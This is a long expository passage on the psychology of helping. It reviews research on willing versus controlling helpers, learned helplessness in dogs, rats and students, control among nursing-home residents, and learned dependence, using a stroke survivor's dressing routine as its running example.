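A helper can avoid every behaviour in the controlling column of the table and still not want to help. Self-determination theorists think people do better when their helper is acting willingly, for the same reasons that people do better when they act willingly themselves.

*When helping helps* (Weinstein and Ryan, 2010) reports four studies of this claim. In one, people kept diaries of the help they gave each day and how they felt. Another varied whether people had a choice about helping. The last two also looked at the recipients, one by observing pairs working on a task together and the other by manipulating the helper's motivation. Willing help was associated with better well-being for both helper and recipient, and the researchers traced this to the satisfaction of their psychological needs.

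But a willing helper probably helps differently. She may smile more, try harder and stay longer. Recipients may have felt better because they got more or friendlier help, not because of what they believed about her reasons.

One way round this is to ask people to imagine the help. *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience* (Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan, 2010) did this in three studies of 80, 115 and 120 students. In one story, you are lost in an unfamiliar city in the evening and ask a stranger the way to your hotel. She always gives you directions, in some versions because she cares about you and thinks it important that you get there, and in others because she would feel like a bad person if she refused.

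The third study added a helper with no stated motive. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the gratitude they expected to feel at 4.43 for the willing helper, 4.12 for the neutral one and 3.80 for the one acting from guilt. For closeness, the scores were 3.54, 3.26 and 2.51. Compared with the neutral helper, guilt lowered closeness by 0.75 points, while willingness raised it by only 0.28. The students seem to have assumed that strangers help fairly willingly unless something suggests otherwise.

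The students rated the willing helper as more caring than the guilty one, unsurprisingly, since the story often said that she cared. Weinstein and colleagues controlled for perceived empathy, unselfishness, similarity, cost and value, and the helper's motive still predicted how close the students expected to feel. The bigger problem is that the stories stated the motive outright. Ana has to guess her helper's motives from a sigh or a glance at the clock, and she may guess wrong. People also don't always predict accurately how they would feel in a situation they have only read about.

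Takebe and Murata (2017), in *Perceived Autonomous Help and Recipients' Well-Being*, ran an experiment that avoids both problems. Japanese students each sat alone, copying 1,000 letters onto ten sheets of paper, and believed that a partner, who did not exist, was working on another task in a different room. After five minutes the experimenter told them that the partner had finished early. Some students then heard that the partner wanted to help if possible, and others heard that the experimenters had decided to ask the partner for help. With the student's agreement, the experimenter took three sheets away, so everyone received the same help from a supposed partner they never met.

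The stated motive made no overall difference to students' pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or self-esteem, but it seemed to matter to some students. Those who worried about returning favours had more unpleasant feelings when the partner had been asked to help (3.02 on a seven-point scale) than when the partner had offered (2.01). Takebe and Murata suggest that people feel less responsible for the cost of help if the helper volunteered it. But students with little need for close relationships had slightly lower self-esteem when the partner had offered, perhaps because they did not expect a stranger to take an interest in them.

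These results are weak evidence in either direction. Only 35 students remained in the analysis, in groups of 17 or 18, and an experiment that small can reliably detect only differences of about a standard deviation or more. Effects limited to certain kinds of people are even harder to establish. The difference in self-esteem was only marginally significant. The manipulation was also weak. Students in the willing group gave an average rating of 3.94 out of 8 for how far the partner had helped by choice. They may not have believed in the partner's enthusiasm, or may have thought the partner just wanted to get the joint task done.

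Takebe and Murata nevertheless recommend telling recipients who worry about being indebted that the help was given willingly, and telling people with little need for closeness that it was not. A helper could follow this advice honestly only when what they said was true.

Baker (2025), in *The Right Support*, studied the helper's motives alongside the kind of help. He gave 1,163 American undergraduates scenarios that varied several features of help, including whether the helper was trying to benefit them or to make a good impression, and surveyed 99 employees over five weeks about help they had received at work. The helper's motives predicted whether recipients felt their needs were met, as did whether the help seemed to strengthen or undercut their own ability to cope. Among the employees, the quality of the help was important for their well-being, and their reactions also depended on how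 competent the help made them feel.

These studies suggest that people like willing helpers more and feel closer to them. There is much less evidence that the helper's motive matters when the help itself is the same. Ana's helper probably doesn't need to enjoy his work to help her well, but he should avoid using his reluctance to hurry her.

### Why well-meaning helpers become controlling

Few people set out to control someone they are helping. Reeve traces much of the control in classrooms to pressure on teachers. Deci and colleagues tested this in 1982 by asking people to teach puzzles to a student. They told some of the teachers that they were responsible for making sure the student performed up to standard. These teachers gave more orders, criticised more and left the student less room to contribute than the others. Cheryl Flink, Ann Boggiano and Marty Barrett found the same in 1990 with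 real elementary school teachers and their fourth-grade classes.

Mothers respond to pressure in a similar way. In 2002 Wendy Grolnick and her colleagues asked 60 mothers to work with their third-grade children on tasks resembling homework. They led some mothers to believe they were responsible for how well their child would do. These mothers were more controlling when the task was to write a poem. Children whose mothers had been more controlling then wrote less creative poems on their own. The experimenters varied the pressure on the mothers but did not directly vary their behaviour, so children who struggled with poetry may also have prompted their mothers to be more controlling.

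This could happen to the helper who sighs. If his agency expects him to get four people dressed by ten o'clock, every minute Ana spends on a cuff makes him later for the next person. Nobody has told him to make her feel guilty, but doing so is a quick way to get her moving.

Ana's own behaviour may add to the pressure. Teachers become more controlling with students who seem unmotivated or disruptive, and Reeve notes that students can affect teachers as much as teachers affect students. If Ana starts to see dressing as the helper's project and stops trying, he will probably press harder, which gives her even less reason to try.

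The helper's position also matters. Teachers have more authority and expertise than their students, and people in the more powerful role tend to talk first and take charge. This happens even when experimenters assign the roles at random, so it isn't only because bossy people end up with power. Ana's helper is in the stronger position from the start because he can button a shirt with two hands and she cannot.

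Many adults also believe that control works. When researchers asked adults how to make reading or computers more enjoyable for a child, the adults rated rewards as more likely to succeed than giving reasons. Deci's experiments suggest the opposite for activities that a child already likes. The mistake is easy to make because a reward usually has an effect within minutes, while any loss of interest appears later, often when the person who gave the reward is no longer watching.

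Observers can reinforce this belief. In the study by Flink and her colleagues, raters thought the controlling teachers were more competent, although their students performed worse. A supervisor who watches for ten minutes might well prefer a brisk helper who gets Ana dressed in five minutes.

Some people are also more inclined by temperament to control others. Teachers who hold authoritarian views, or who teach mainly because of outside pressure or guilt, tend to be more controlling with their students.

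Helpers can, however, learn to support autonomy. In 2011 Yu-Lan Su and Johnmarshall Reeve pooled 19 studies of programmes that teach this to people such as teachers, parents and health workers. Participants became more supportive than non-participants by about 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a training programme. But training does not change the conditions helpers return to. Ana's helper would still have three more people to dress by ten, even if he had learned to wait for her to finish a button.

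## Learned helplessness and control over outcomes

When Ana's helper is running late, he sometimes gives up waiting and dresses her himself. He is quick and friendly, and she is dressed by nine whether or not she tries to help. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what happens to animals and people when nothing they do makes a difference, beginning with dogs given electric shocks they could not stop. Ana's situation is far milder, but it also has zero contingency, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on what she does.

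### Contingency

Contingency is how far an outcome depends on what someone does. Psychologists calculate it as the chance of the outcome if one acts, minus its chance if one does not:

contingency = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

The table shows this calculation for two dogs and for two of Ana's mornings. One dog can end a shock at once by pressing a panel with its head; otherwise the shock lasts 30 seconds. The other dog's panel does nothing, and its shocks always last five seconds. Suppose that on mornings when her helper waits, Ana manages to dress by nine o'clock seven times out of ten if she tries, and never if she does not.

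| Situation | Outcome | Chance if one acts | Chance if one does not | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a working panel | Shock ends within five seconds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with a useless panel | Shock ends within five seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, when her helper waits | Dressed by nine | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ana, when her helper dresses her | Dressed by nine | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ana is most likely to be dressed by nine on the mornings when her own efforts make the least difference. Contingency measures only her influence over the outcome, so it can be zero even when she is glad of the outcome.

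In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) call an outcome uncontrollable when its contingency is zero for everything the subject might do. Ana's struggle with the sleeve may not affect whether she gets dressed, but if her helper stops when she says "leave it, I'll do it", she still controls the outcome by speaking. Contingency can also be negative. If he always brought breakfast when she stayed in bed and never when she got up, getting up would have a contingency of −1, and she could control whether breakfast came by staying in bed or getting up.

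The second half of the formula was new to learning theory. Behaviourists had assumed that animals learn from how often a reward follows an action. But Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, point out that an animal would also have to notice what happens when it does nothing, or it could not tell causing an outcome from merely coinciding with it. If Ana counted only the mornings when she tried to help, she would find that trying worked every time. (Mutual information, which the mathematics of empowerment uses, extends the same comparison to many actions and outcomes at once.)

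### The dogs that stopped trying

The research started by accident. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, had given dogs a series of shocks, each signalled by a tone. When they later put the dogs in a box where jumping a barrier would end a shock, most never learned to jump. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, found the same without the tone. They even found it in dogs paralysed by a drug during the first shocks, which could not have learned a movement then that later interfered with jumping.

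*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs to test whether the dogs failed to escape simply because they had suffered too much.

The experimenters strapped the first group into hammocks and gave each dog 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing a panel beside its head, and all eight learned to do so. The second group's panels did nothing. The experimenters "yoked" these dogs to the first group by making each shock last as long as the first group's average for the same trial. The yoked dogs therefore received the same amount of shock, a total of 226 seconds, but had no control over it. The third group received no shocks.

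A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box divided into two compartments by a barrier as high as the dog's shoulder. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could escape the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started.

| First day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
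| Shocks they could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks, with no way to stop them | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups differed only in control, so pain alone could not explain why the yoked dogs did so badly. Psychologists use the term learned helplessness for the passivity and distress that follow bad events an animal cannot control, but not equally bad events it can control.

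Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs from the first group for failing to learn to press the panel. These dogs might have been poor learners in general, so excluding them could have made the group's results look better. They tested one of the two in the box 48 hours later, and it escaped normally. That is weak reassurance, since Overmier and Seligman had found that even dogs given inescapable shocks escaped normally if they were first tested in the box 48 hours later. But if both excluded dogs had failed all ten trials, the group's average would have risen only to about 4.1 failures, still far below 7.25.

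In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs learn to escape in the box before giving them inescapable shocks in the hammock. These dogs pressed the useless panels more than other dogs and later escaped from the box normally, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunisation. Dogs that first received inescapable shocks in the box were not protected, so the protection came from escaping, not from knowing the box.

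Roughly a third of the 150 or so dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 did not become helpless. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape on their own. This help was extremely controlling, but it let the dogs learn that moving worked.

Maier and Seligman thought the yoked dogs had learned that shocks stopped regardless of what they did, and so expected the same in the shuttle box and saw no point in trying. This expectation also made it hard for the dogs to learn from success. About a third of helpless dogs jumped the barrier once, escaped the shock, and then went back to lying still.

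### Students and loud noise

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) extended the dog experiments to people. The study divided 96 students at the University of Portland into three groups. One group heard a very loud tone 30 times and could stop it with a button, another heard the tones but had a button that did nothing, and the third went straight to the final test. In the test, everyone could stop a tone by sliding a knob to one end of a box, and to the opposite end on the next trial. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the trials, compared with 13 per cent for those whose button had worked and 11 per cent for those who had heard no tones before.

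Hiroto did not match the groups' exposure to noise, so students with the useless button heard about five seconds of it per trial and the others heard 1.4. The two groups rated the noise as equally unpleasant, but the extra noise may still have worn down the students with the useless button. Hiroto also told half the students that the test depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. Those who thought they were guessing responded more slowly, even though everyone used the same knob.

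*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) then repeated the work with matched noise and also tested whether helplessness spreads between unlike tasks. Some students heard noise that they could or could not stop. Others saw patterned cards and had to work out which feature the experimenter had in mind. Some of these students got problems with no answer, and the experimenter said "correct" and "incorrect" on a schedule fixed in advance. Afterwards the students were tested on either the knob or a set of anagrams. Pairing each treatment with each test gave four experiments, each with 24 students in three groups.

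Students who had noise they could not stop did worse on the knob and generally worse on the anagrams. Students with insoluble problems also did worse on the knob, but not reliably worse on the anagrams. Hiroto and Seligman repeated the test of insoluble problems and anagrams with new students, using four problems instead of three, and this time found a difference. Trying again after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, and the groups had only eight students each, so the evidence that helplessness spreads from puzzle to puzzle is weaker than the evidence for the other combinations.

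In the noise experiments, the comparison group heard the same tones for the same time as the students with the useless button, and could not stop them either. But nobody had told the comparison group there was a way to stop the noise, so they sat and listened. The other students tried to stop it, and a red light flashed 45 times to signal that they had failed. The comparison group did better in the test than the students who had tried.

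So having no control over the outcome did little to people who were not trying to change it. Those who suffered had repeatedly tried and failed to get an outcome they wanted. They also rated the first stage as far more frustrating than the successful students did. When Ana lies back while someone buttons her shirt, she is more like the students who listened than those who kept pressing.

Hiroto and Seligman also acknowledged that, because the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, their passivity may not have extended beyond the laboratory.

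### How people explain their failures

Unlike dogs, people try to explain why their actions have no effect. In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and the British psychologist John Teasdale revised the theory to take account of these explanations. They argued that helplessness in people depends on whether they blame themselves or something outside, whether they expect the cause to last, and how much of their life they think it affects. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, summarise these as internal or external, stable or unstable, and global or specific causes.

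Suppose Ana cannot fasten her cardigan. If she blames its tiny buttons, she sees the cause as external and specific, and she will probably try again with another cardigan. If she thinks her hand is stiff today, she sees the cause as internal but likely to pass. If she decides she has been useless since the stroke, she sees the cause as internal, stable and global, and Abramson and her colleagues would expect her to think less of herself and to stop trying at other things too.

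How a helper takes over a task can affect why Ana thinks he did it. If he says "I'm late today, shall I do it?", he gives her a reason that has nothing to do with her hand. If he takes over in silence, she has to supply her own reason, and she may conclude that he has given up on her.

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from questionnaires. In 1986 Paul Sweeney, Karen Anderson and Scott Bailey pooled 104 studies and found that people who blamed bad events on internal, stable and global causes tended to be more depressed. But depressed people also judge themselves harshly, so the depression may come first.

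The 1978 version also made the theory harder to test. If someone copes well with an uncontrollable event, a defender of the theory can say the person must have explained it in a harmless way. As with the children whose mothers chose for them, researchers would need to record the explanation before they see how the person copes.

### Learning control instead of helplessness

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation of learned helplessness. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that an animal can learn that it has control, which prevents the passivity.

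The experiment with three groups of dogs could not distinguish the old account from the new one, because both predict that only the yoked dogs will later fail to escape. On the old account, the yoked dogs learned that they were helpless, while the dogs with working panels had nothing harmful to learn. On the new account, the shocks pushed both groups towards passivity, but learning that they had control prevented this in the dogs with working panels.

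Experiments on rats' brains distinguished between the two accounts. In Maier's laboratory, rats received tail shocks in a small box. Some could end each shock by turning a wheel, and yoked rats could not. Baratta and colleagues describe how shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin, and how this release leads to the passivity. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the cluster's activity.

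In one experiment, researchers switched off this part of the cortex while rats turned the wheel to stop shocks. The rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later behaved like rats that had never had control. In another experiment, they activated the region in rats that could not stop the shocks, and those rats later escaped normally. If passivity came from learning that nothing works, the rats in the second experiment should have been passive.

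The new account also explains why the passivity usually fades within two or three days, which would be odd if it came from something the animals had learned about the world. The shocks disable a receptor that normally limits serotonin release, and the receptor recovers in a few days. The protection that animals gain from having control lasts far longer. Rats that learned to stop shocks at 35 days old still resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. However, the account does not obviously explain why dogs given several sessions of inescapable shock in the early experiments were still helpless after a week, since the receptor recovers within days.

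Stress hormones rose as much with escapable shock as with inescapable shock, and control did not protect female rats. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but they seemed to learn the movement as a habit, through a different brain circuit. When the researchers blocked dopamine's effect on one part of the prefrontal cortex, the females relied less on habit and were protected. So protection required the rat to stop the shock and also to register, in some sense, that its own action was stopping it.

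The new account fits Hiroto and Seligman's experiments with students less well. The students rated the tone as only moderately unpleasant, and insoluble puzzles are very different from a long series of shocks, yet both the tone and the puzzles seemed to make people give up. Perhaps people can learn from repeated failure to expect more failure, as in the old theory, even if passivity in rats arises differently.

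The revision changes what a helper should worry about. On the old account, any event that Ana cannot influence, even a pleasant one, might teach her that she is helpless. Baratta and colleagues recall that they once expected uncontrollable food to make animals passive. On the new account, the danger is prolonged distress, and someone who relieves it does Ana good even if she had no part in relieving it. But she gains protection only by dealing with something difficult and finding that her actions work. Baratta and colleagues suggest that people who have only good experiences may never build this protection. They call their conclusions for human therapy speculative, since these depend on people and rats detecting control in similar ways.

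### Control in care homes

In the 1970s, several researchers wondered whether old people in institutions declined partly because staff decided everything for them. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested this in a Connecticut nursing home (*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, 1976). The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. These residents could make choices, and each looked after a plant. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff looked after the plants.

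For a resident on the second of these floors, the plant was a small example of a good outcome with zero contingency, because it would grow whether or not she remembered it. Langer and Rodin reported that residents who had more choice and responsibility became more alert, more active and happier than the others. Eighteen months later, nurses still rated those residents higher, and fewer of them had died (7 of 47, compared with 13 of 44 on the other floor).

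The study became famous for its death rates, but the original test of the difference between them was wrong. Rodin and Langer published a correction, which the psychologist Christopher Green checked in a post to a mailing list for psychology teachers. According to Green (2014), the test statistic fell from 3.14 to 1.74, with a p-value of about 0.08. If the treatment made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Green's own test on the raw numbers was not significant either. The odds of dying were still 2.4 times as high on the comparison floor, a large difference that chance could plausibly explain.

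Besides chance, differences between the floors could explain the result. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that the researchers picked two floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor got which treatment. Statistical tests that treat the 91 residents as independent ignore this. With only one floor per treatment, the experiment can't separate the treatment's effect from that of anything else that affected a whole floor, such as a kinder night nurse or an outbreak of flu. The database also lists a non-response rate of 51 per cent, leaving 45 people.

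The treatment combined a speech, some choices and a plant, so we cannot tell which mattered. Residents on the comparison floor heard a speech about how much the staff would do for them. This may have discouraged some who had been managing well, so that floor was not a neutral baseline.

Richard Schulz (1976) ran a cleaner test of control. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which had visits from college students over about two months. Residents in the first group chose when the student came and how long the visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when to expect the student. Those in the third had neither a say nor advance notice, and the fourth group had no visits.

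Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and well-being than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who only knew when a visit was coming did just as well, so control seems to have added nothing beyond predictability. If Ana's agency told her each evening who would be coming and when, she might get much of the benefit, though she would still have no say over the timetable.

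Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended, and reported in 1978 that the benefits had disappeared. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply, while those in the other two groups had stayed about the same. Each group started with only ten people, so one or two illnesses could account for much of this difference, but the follow-up did not find the lasting improvement that Rodin and Langer had reported.

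Schulz and Hanusa drew on the 1978 account of how people explain events. Langer and Rodin's residents heard that they were capable of running their own lives, which is a stable, internal cause that would outlast the experiment. Schulz's residents had control because of a student, and lost it when the student left. They may also have come to expect something that was then taken away. Both explanations came after the results, but they suggest caution about giving people influence for only a few weeks. If a helper lets Ana set the time of his visits all spring and then returns her to the agency's timetable, she may end up worse off than before.

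### Can kind help cause helplessness?

Ana's helper does her no harm when he dresses her, and she may enjoy the company. Being dressed could make her helpless only if good outcomes that she does not influence make people passive in the same way as bad ones. In their 1967 paper, Seligman and Maier asked whether an animal that got rewards for nothing would be slower to learn to work for them.

The first evidence came from a 1973 experiment in which Engberg, Hansen and colleagues trained some pigeons to press a pedal for food and gave others food regardless of what they did. All the pigeons then had to learn to peck a lit disc. Those that had worked for food learned fastest, and those given free food learned slowest, behind pigeons that had received hardly any training.

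Other researchers objected that pigeons will peck a lit disc that signals food even when pecking achieves nothing, so the test did not measure whether the birds had learned to influence anything. The pigeons given free food had also probably spent their time standing by the feeder, and may have stayed there out of habit. Welker answered part of this in 1974 by testing pigeons on the pedal instead, where pressing produced food. Those that had received free food were again slower to learn, especially when they had to press three times.

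A pigeon may be slow to press the pedal because it has learned, sensibly, to wait by the feeder. Maier and Seligman themselves warned that many of these experiments had other possible explanations.

Experiments on people give less support to the idea that lack of control alone causes helplessness. In 1976 James Benson and Kevin Kennelly gave students insoluble problems. Those told that every answer was right saw that their success had nothing to do with what they did, but they were not impaired on later anagrams. Those who were also told "incorrect" on a fixed schedule were impaired. The impairment seems to have come from being told they were wrong, rather than from the lack of control itself.

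Unearned success can do a different kind of harm. In 1978 Steven Berglas and Edward Jones told students that they had done very well on a test, although some had been given impossible problems. Before a second test, the students could choose between a drug that was supposed to improve their performance and one that was supposed to impair it. Men who had been given impossible problems chose the impairing drug more often than men who had earned their success, apparently to have an excuse if they failed. They doubted that they could succeed again, but they were not passive.

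Schulz's surprise visits, which were pleasant but outside the residents' control, are the closest of these experiments to everyday kindness. Compared with no visits, they did the residents no measurable harm and little good. The evidence that uncontrollable good outcomes cause helplessness is weak. It consists mostly of a few animal experiments with plausible rival explanations, and the best human comparison is evidence against it.

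Help can still produce helplessness if the person experiences it as bad. Suppose the helper pulls Ana's weak arm through the sleeve and it hurts. She asks him to slow down, but he carries on. She tries to do it herself, and he moves her hand away. He may mean well, but she is now in much the same position as the yoked dogs. His friendliness matters less than whether she can change what he does by objecting.

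Even when the help is pleasant, Ana loses chances to practise, and she may never learn that she could have managed the sleeve. She may also come to rely on help because it brings her attention she doesn't get when she manages alone. Psychologists call this learned dependence, and it doesn't require shocks or failures.

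## Doing tasks for people who could do them

Suppose Ana can now put on her own shirt in twelve minutes, but her helper does it for her in three. The help is painless and she enjoys his company. After two months of this, she could still be worse off than if he had waited while she did it herself.

She will have had no practice, and if he leaves quickly on the mornings when she manages alone, she has a reason to keep needing him. She may also have come to believe she can't do it, as she thinks he does.

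These harms need different remedies. Ana could make up for the lost practice by working on her buttons in the afternoon, even if he dressed her every morning, but she would still believe he had given up on her. If he told her every day how capable she was, she would still lose his company by managing alone.

### Losing practice

The clearest evidence about practice after a stroke comes from research on weak arms. When the psychologist Edward Taub cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb of monkeys, they stopped using the limb, although they could still move it. Their first attempts to use it had failed, and they had learned to get by on the other three. When Taub tied up the good forelimb, the monkeys started using the bad one again. He suspected that many people with strokes stop using an arm for the same reason.

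In 2006 Steven Wolf and his colleagues reported a trial of a treatment based on this idea in 222 people, three to nine months after a stroke. For two weeks, the treated group wore a mitt on the better hand for most of the day and practised everyday movements with the weaker one. A year later, their average time on a set of arm tasks fell from 19.3 seconds to 9.3. In the group that received usual care, it fell from 24.0 seconds to 17.7.

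A helper can make it unnecessary for Ana to use her weak arm, just as her good hand can. But the trial tested hours of supervised training, which is far more practice than she would get from a helper letting her fasten her own cuff. It also included only people who could already move the weak hand to some degree. It shows that practice can restore movement, but not how much movement people lose when someone else dresses them.

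### What people conclude when someone takes over

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had run the nursing-home study with the plants, tested whether help can make people perform worse. They gave 72 nursing-home residents a simple jigsaw puzzle and then randomly assigned them to three groups. Over several sessions, staff helped the first group complete the puzzle and gave the second group only spoken encouragement. The third group had no sessions. Then everyone tried the puzzle again.

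Residents who had received only encouragement completed more of the puzzle than before and worked faster. Those who had received help did worse than before, and those left alone hardly changed.

The group without sessions is the most informative comparison. Those residents had no practice either, so lost practice alone would not explain why the helped residents fell behind them. Something about the help seems to have set people back, perhaps by making them less sure of themselves or getting them used to waiting for someone to pass them the next piece.

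Each group had only about 24 people, so only large differences would have shown up reliably. The researchers also tested people soon after the sessions, on a puzzle that probably mattered little to them. It may be harder to persuade people that they can't do something they have done for decades, such as dressing themselves.

Children have less experience to weigh against an adult's apparent opinion. In 2021 Julia Leonard, Allyson Mackey and their colleagues published one observational study and two experiments on what happens when adults take over from four- and five-year-olds. In the observational study, parents who took over more often during a difficult task described their children as less persistent. This could mean that taking over discourages children, or that parents step in more for children who give up easily.

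The experiments removed that ambiguity because the researchers decided which treatment each child got. In one, at a children's museum in Philadelphia, they randomly assigned 90 children to three groups, according to LA School Report. An adult patiently taught the children in one group, and in another the adult stepped in and finished the task. Children whose task the adult had finished gave up sooner on a later one. In the second experiment, children also persisted less after an adult took over.

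Children in the teaching group also had an adult's help, so the loss of persistence came from the way the adult helped. Mackey's explanation is that children who see an adult step in learn that "you didn't think they could do it". But children might also give up sooner because they expect an adult to finish the job, whatever they think of their own ability. Both experiments measured persistence shortly afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it adds up over years of parents doing tasks for their children.

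Other research supports Mackey's explanation more directly. In 1990 Sandra Graham and George Barker showed children a film of pupils doing arithmetic, in which the teacher gave one pupil unrequested help. School-age children judged that pupil less able than a classmate who did equally well without help.

People draw similar conclusions about themselves. *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (Nadler, 2002) describes experiments by Madeline Heilman and her colleagues in which women became leaders of a task. Women who were told that the researchers had chosen them because of their sex went on to choose an easier task than women chosen on merit. Those who were also told that they were well qualified chose tasks as demanding as anyone's.

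If this carries over to everyday help, Ana's helper can take over on some mornings without discouraging her, as long as she has good reason to believe he knows what she can do.

### When helpers reward dependence

The German psychologist Margret Baltes studied whether old people become dependent because the people around them reward it. She watched carers and residents during the morning routine in nursing homes and recorded what each did immediately after the other acted.

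Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, observed six staff members on one ward and the 48 residents in their care for an hour each morning over 11 days. The four observers agreed closely in their classifications. They counted a resident who washed her own face as behaving independently, and one who asked for or accepted help with it as behaving dependently.

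Staff almost always responded to residents' dependent behaviour with help that supported the dependence, while their most common response to independent behaviour was to do nothing. A woman who did up her own buttons would usually get no comment, while one who held out her arms would be talked to and helped to dress. In another nursing home, where observers followed 36 residents over 23 days, staff were more likely to respond to independent behaviour by taking over than by encouraging it.

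According to Baltes, residents learn dependence because it brings them a carer's attention, which may be the best reward available to someone who spends most of the day alone.

#### Dependence without helplessness

Learned dependence looks like learned helplessness because in both cases someone who could act doesn't. They differ in whether behaviour affects what happens. The yoked dogs in the helplessness experiments could not affect the shocks whatever they did, whereas a resident who waits for help reliably gets attention by waiting.

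Suppose Ana's helper sits down and talks with her on nine mornings in ten when she asks him to dress her, but on only two in ten when she dresses herself. Asking for help then has a contingency of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for company, although its contingency for being dressed by nine is still zero. Asking usually gets Ana the company she wants, but a visitor who noticed only the dressing might conclude that she had given up.

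The remedies differ as well. A helpless person needs to find out that her actions have effects. Ana already knows this, and would need another way to get company. Her helper could talk to her while she does her own buttons, which would reward independence instead. Or he could stay for ten minutes every morning, whether or not she dressed herself. She would have no influence over whether he stayed, but she would have his company every day and no reason to hold out her arms for it. People can therefore be better off with less control over something they want, if they no longer have to do anything to get it.

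#### How strong the evidence is

Baltes's observations show the order of events, but not that attention made people dependent. *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, which her team published three years later, added evidence on this question. Observers watched 40 residents for 14 days on three occasions, three months apart. Again, other people consistently supported dependent self-care, and no particular response followed independent self-care.

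Residents' behaviour hardly changed between the three occasions, and the pattern was similar for people who had lived in the home for a long or a short time. This fits the theory poorly, because if staff were steadily teaching people to be dependent, residents should become more dependent the longer they stay. On the first ward Baltes studied, residents also behaved independently more often than dependently, although hardly anyone responded to their independent behaviour. Perhaps people learn the pattern in their first weeks and change little afterwards, or perhaps they find it worthwhile to do things like button their own clothes even when nobody notices.

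Silence can also mean different things. A carer who stands back so that a resident can finish putting on a sleeve is giving good help, even if an observer has no response to record.

Studies that changed how staff behaved give better evidence that the dependence is learned. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, report that old people who had depended on others for self-care became independent again when carers gave them prompts, enough time and rewards. In 1994 Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susan Zank reported that residents did more for themselves after the researchers trained staff to support independence. A person who starts washing her own face after a few weeks of prompts must already have been able to do it or relearn it.

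#### Dependence as a sensible choice

Baltes did not think that old people should always do as much as possible for themselves. She and her husband, the psychologist Paul Baltes, proposed that people age well by concentrating on fewer goals (selection), finding new means to reach them when the old means fail (compensation), and putting their remaining strength into getting better at what matters most (optimisation). Baltes and Carstensen's example is an old marathon runner who enters fewer and easier races, warms up for longer, changes his shoes and follows a special diet.

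Another person can be one of the new means. Baltes and Carstensen mention hiring someone to cook, or asking a companion to write one's letters. A woman might become dependent on someone else for cooking so that she still has the strength to visit her sister.

They also point out that someone who insists on managing alone may become isolated, whereas relying on others can bring people into the house. If Ana's helper is the only person she sees before noon, it may be reasonable for her to let him do her buttons in exchange for his conversation, though she should not have to make that trade.

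Yet Baltes and Carstensen also thought that many old people live in surroundings that are too undemanding, and that overprotection stops them from using abilities they still have. Their two claims are compatible, but they make it hard for a carer to judge dependence by looking. One resident might hold out her arms to be dressed because she is saving her strength for the garden, and another because nobody speaks to her otherwise. To tell them apart, a carer could offer the same company without dressing the resident, or find out what she does with the strength she saves.

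### The means or the full solution

Nadler, a social psychologist at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes "autonomy-oriented" help, which gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, from "dependency-oriented" help, which gives them the whole solution. The two kinds differ in what recipients can do afterwards, and Nadler argued that they also differ in how they affect recipients' status. Ana's teacher gives the first kind, and the helper who dresses her gives the second.

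Nadler's "autonomy" is closer to what Deci and Ryan would call independence. A teacher who shamed Ana into learning to dress with one hand would be giving autonomy-oriented help in Nadler's sense, because Ana would then be able to dress herself. A helper who dressed her at her request would be giving dependency-oriented help while respecting her wishes.

Giving someone tools implies that she can deal with the problem once she has them, while giving her a full solution implies that she cannot contribute. The same inference discourages children when adults finish their tasks, but Nadler was mainly interested in how it works between groups that differ in power.

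Nadler argued that a higher-status group may prefer to give a lower-status group full solutions rather than tools, because recipients of full solutions will still need help the next time, whereas tools would let them catch up. He cited a study in which Canadians who saw immigrants as economic competitors opposed giving them help that would make them self-sufficient. He did not think that power explains all help between groups, and accepted that high-status people also help out of sympathy.

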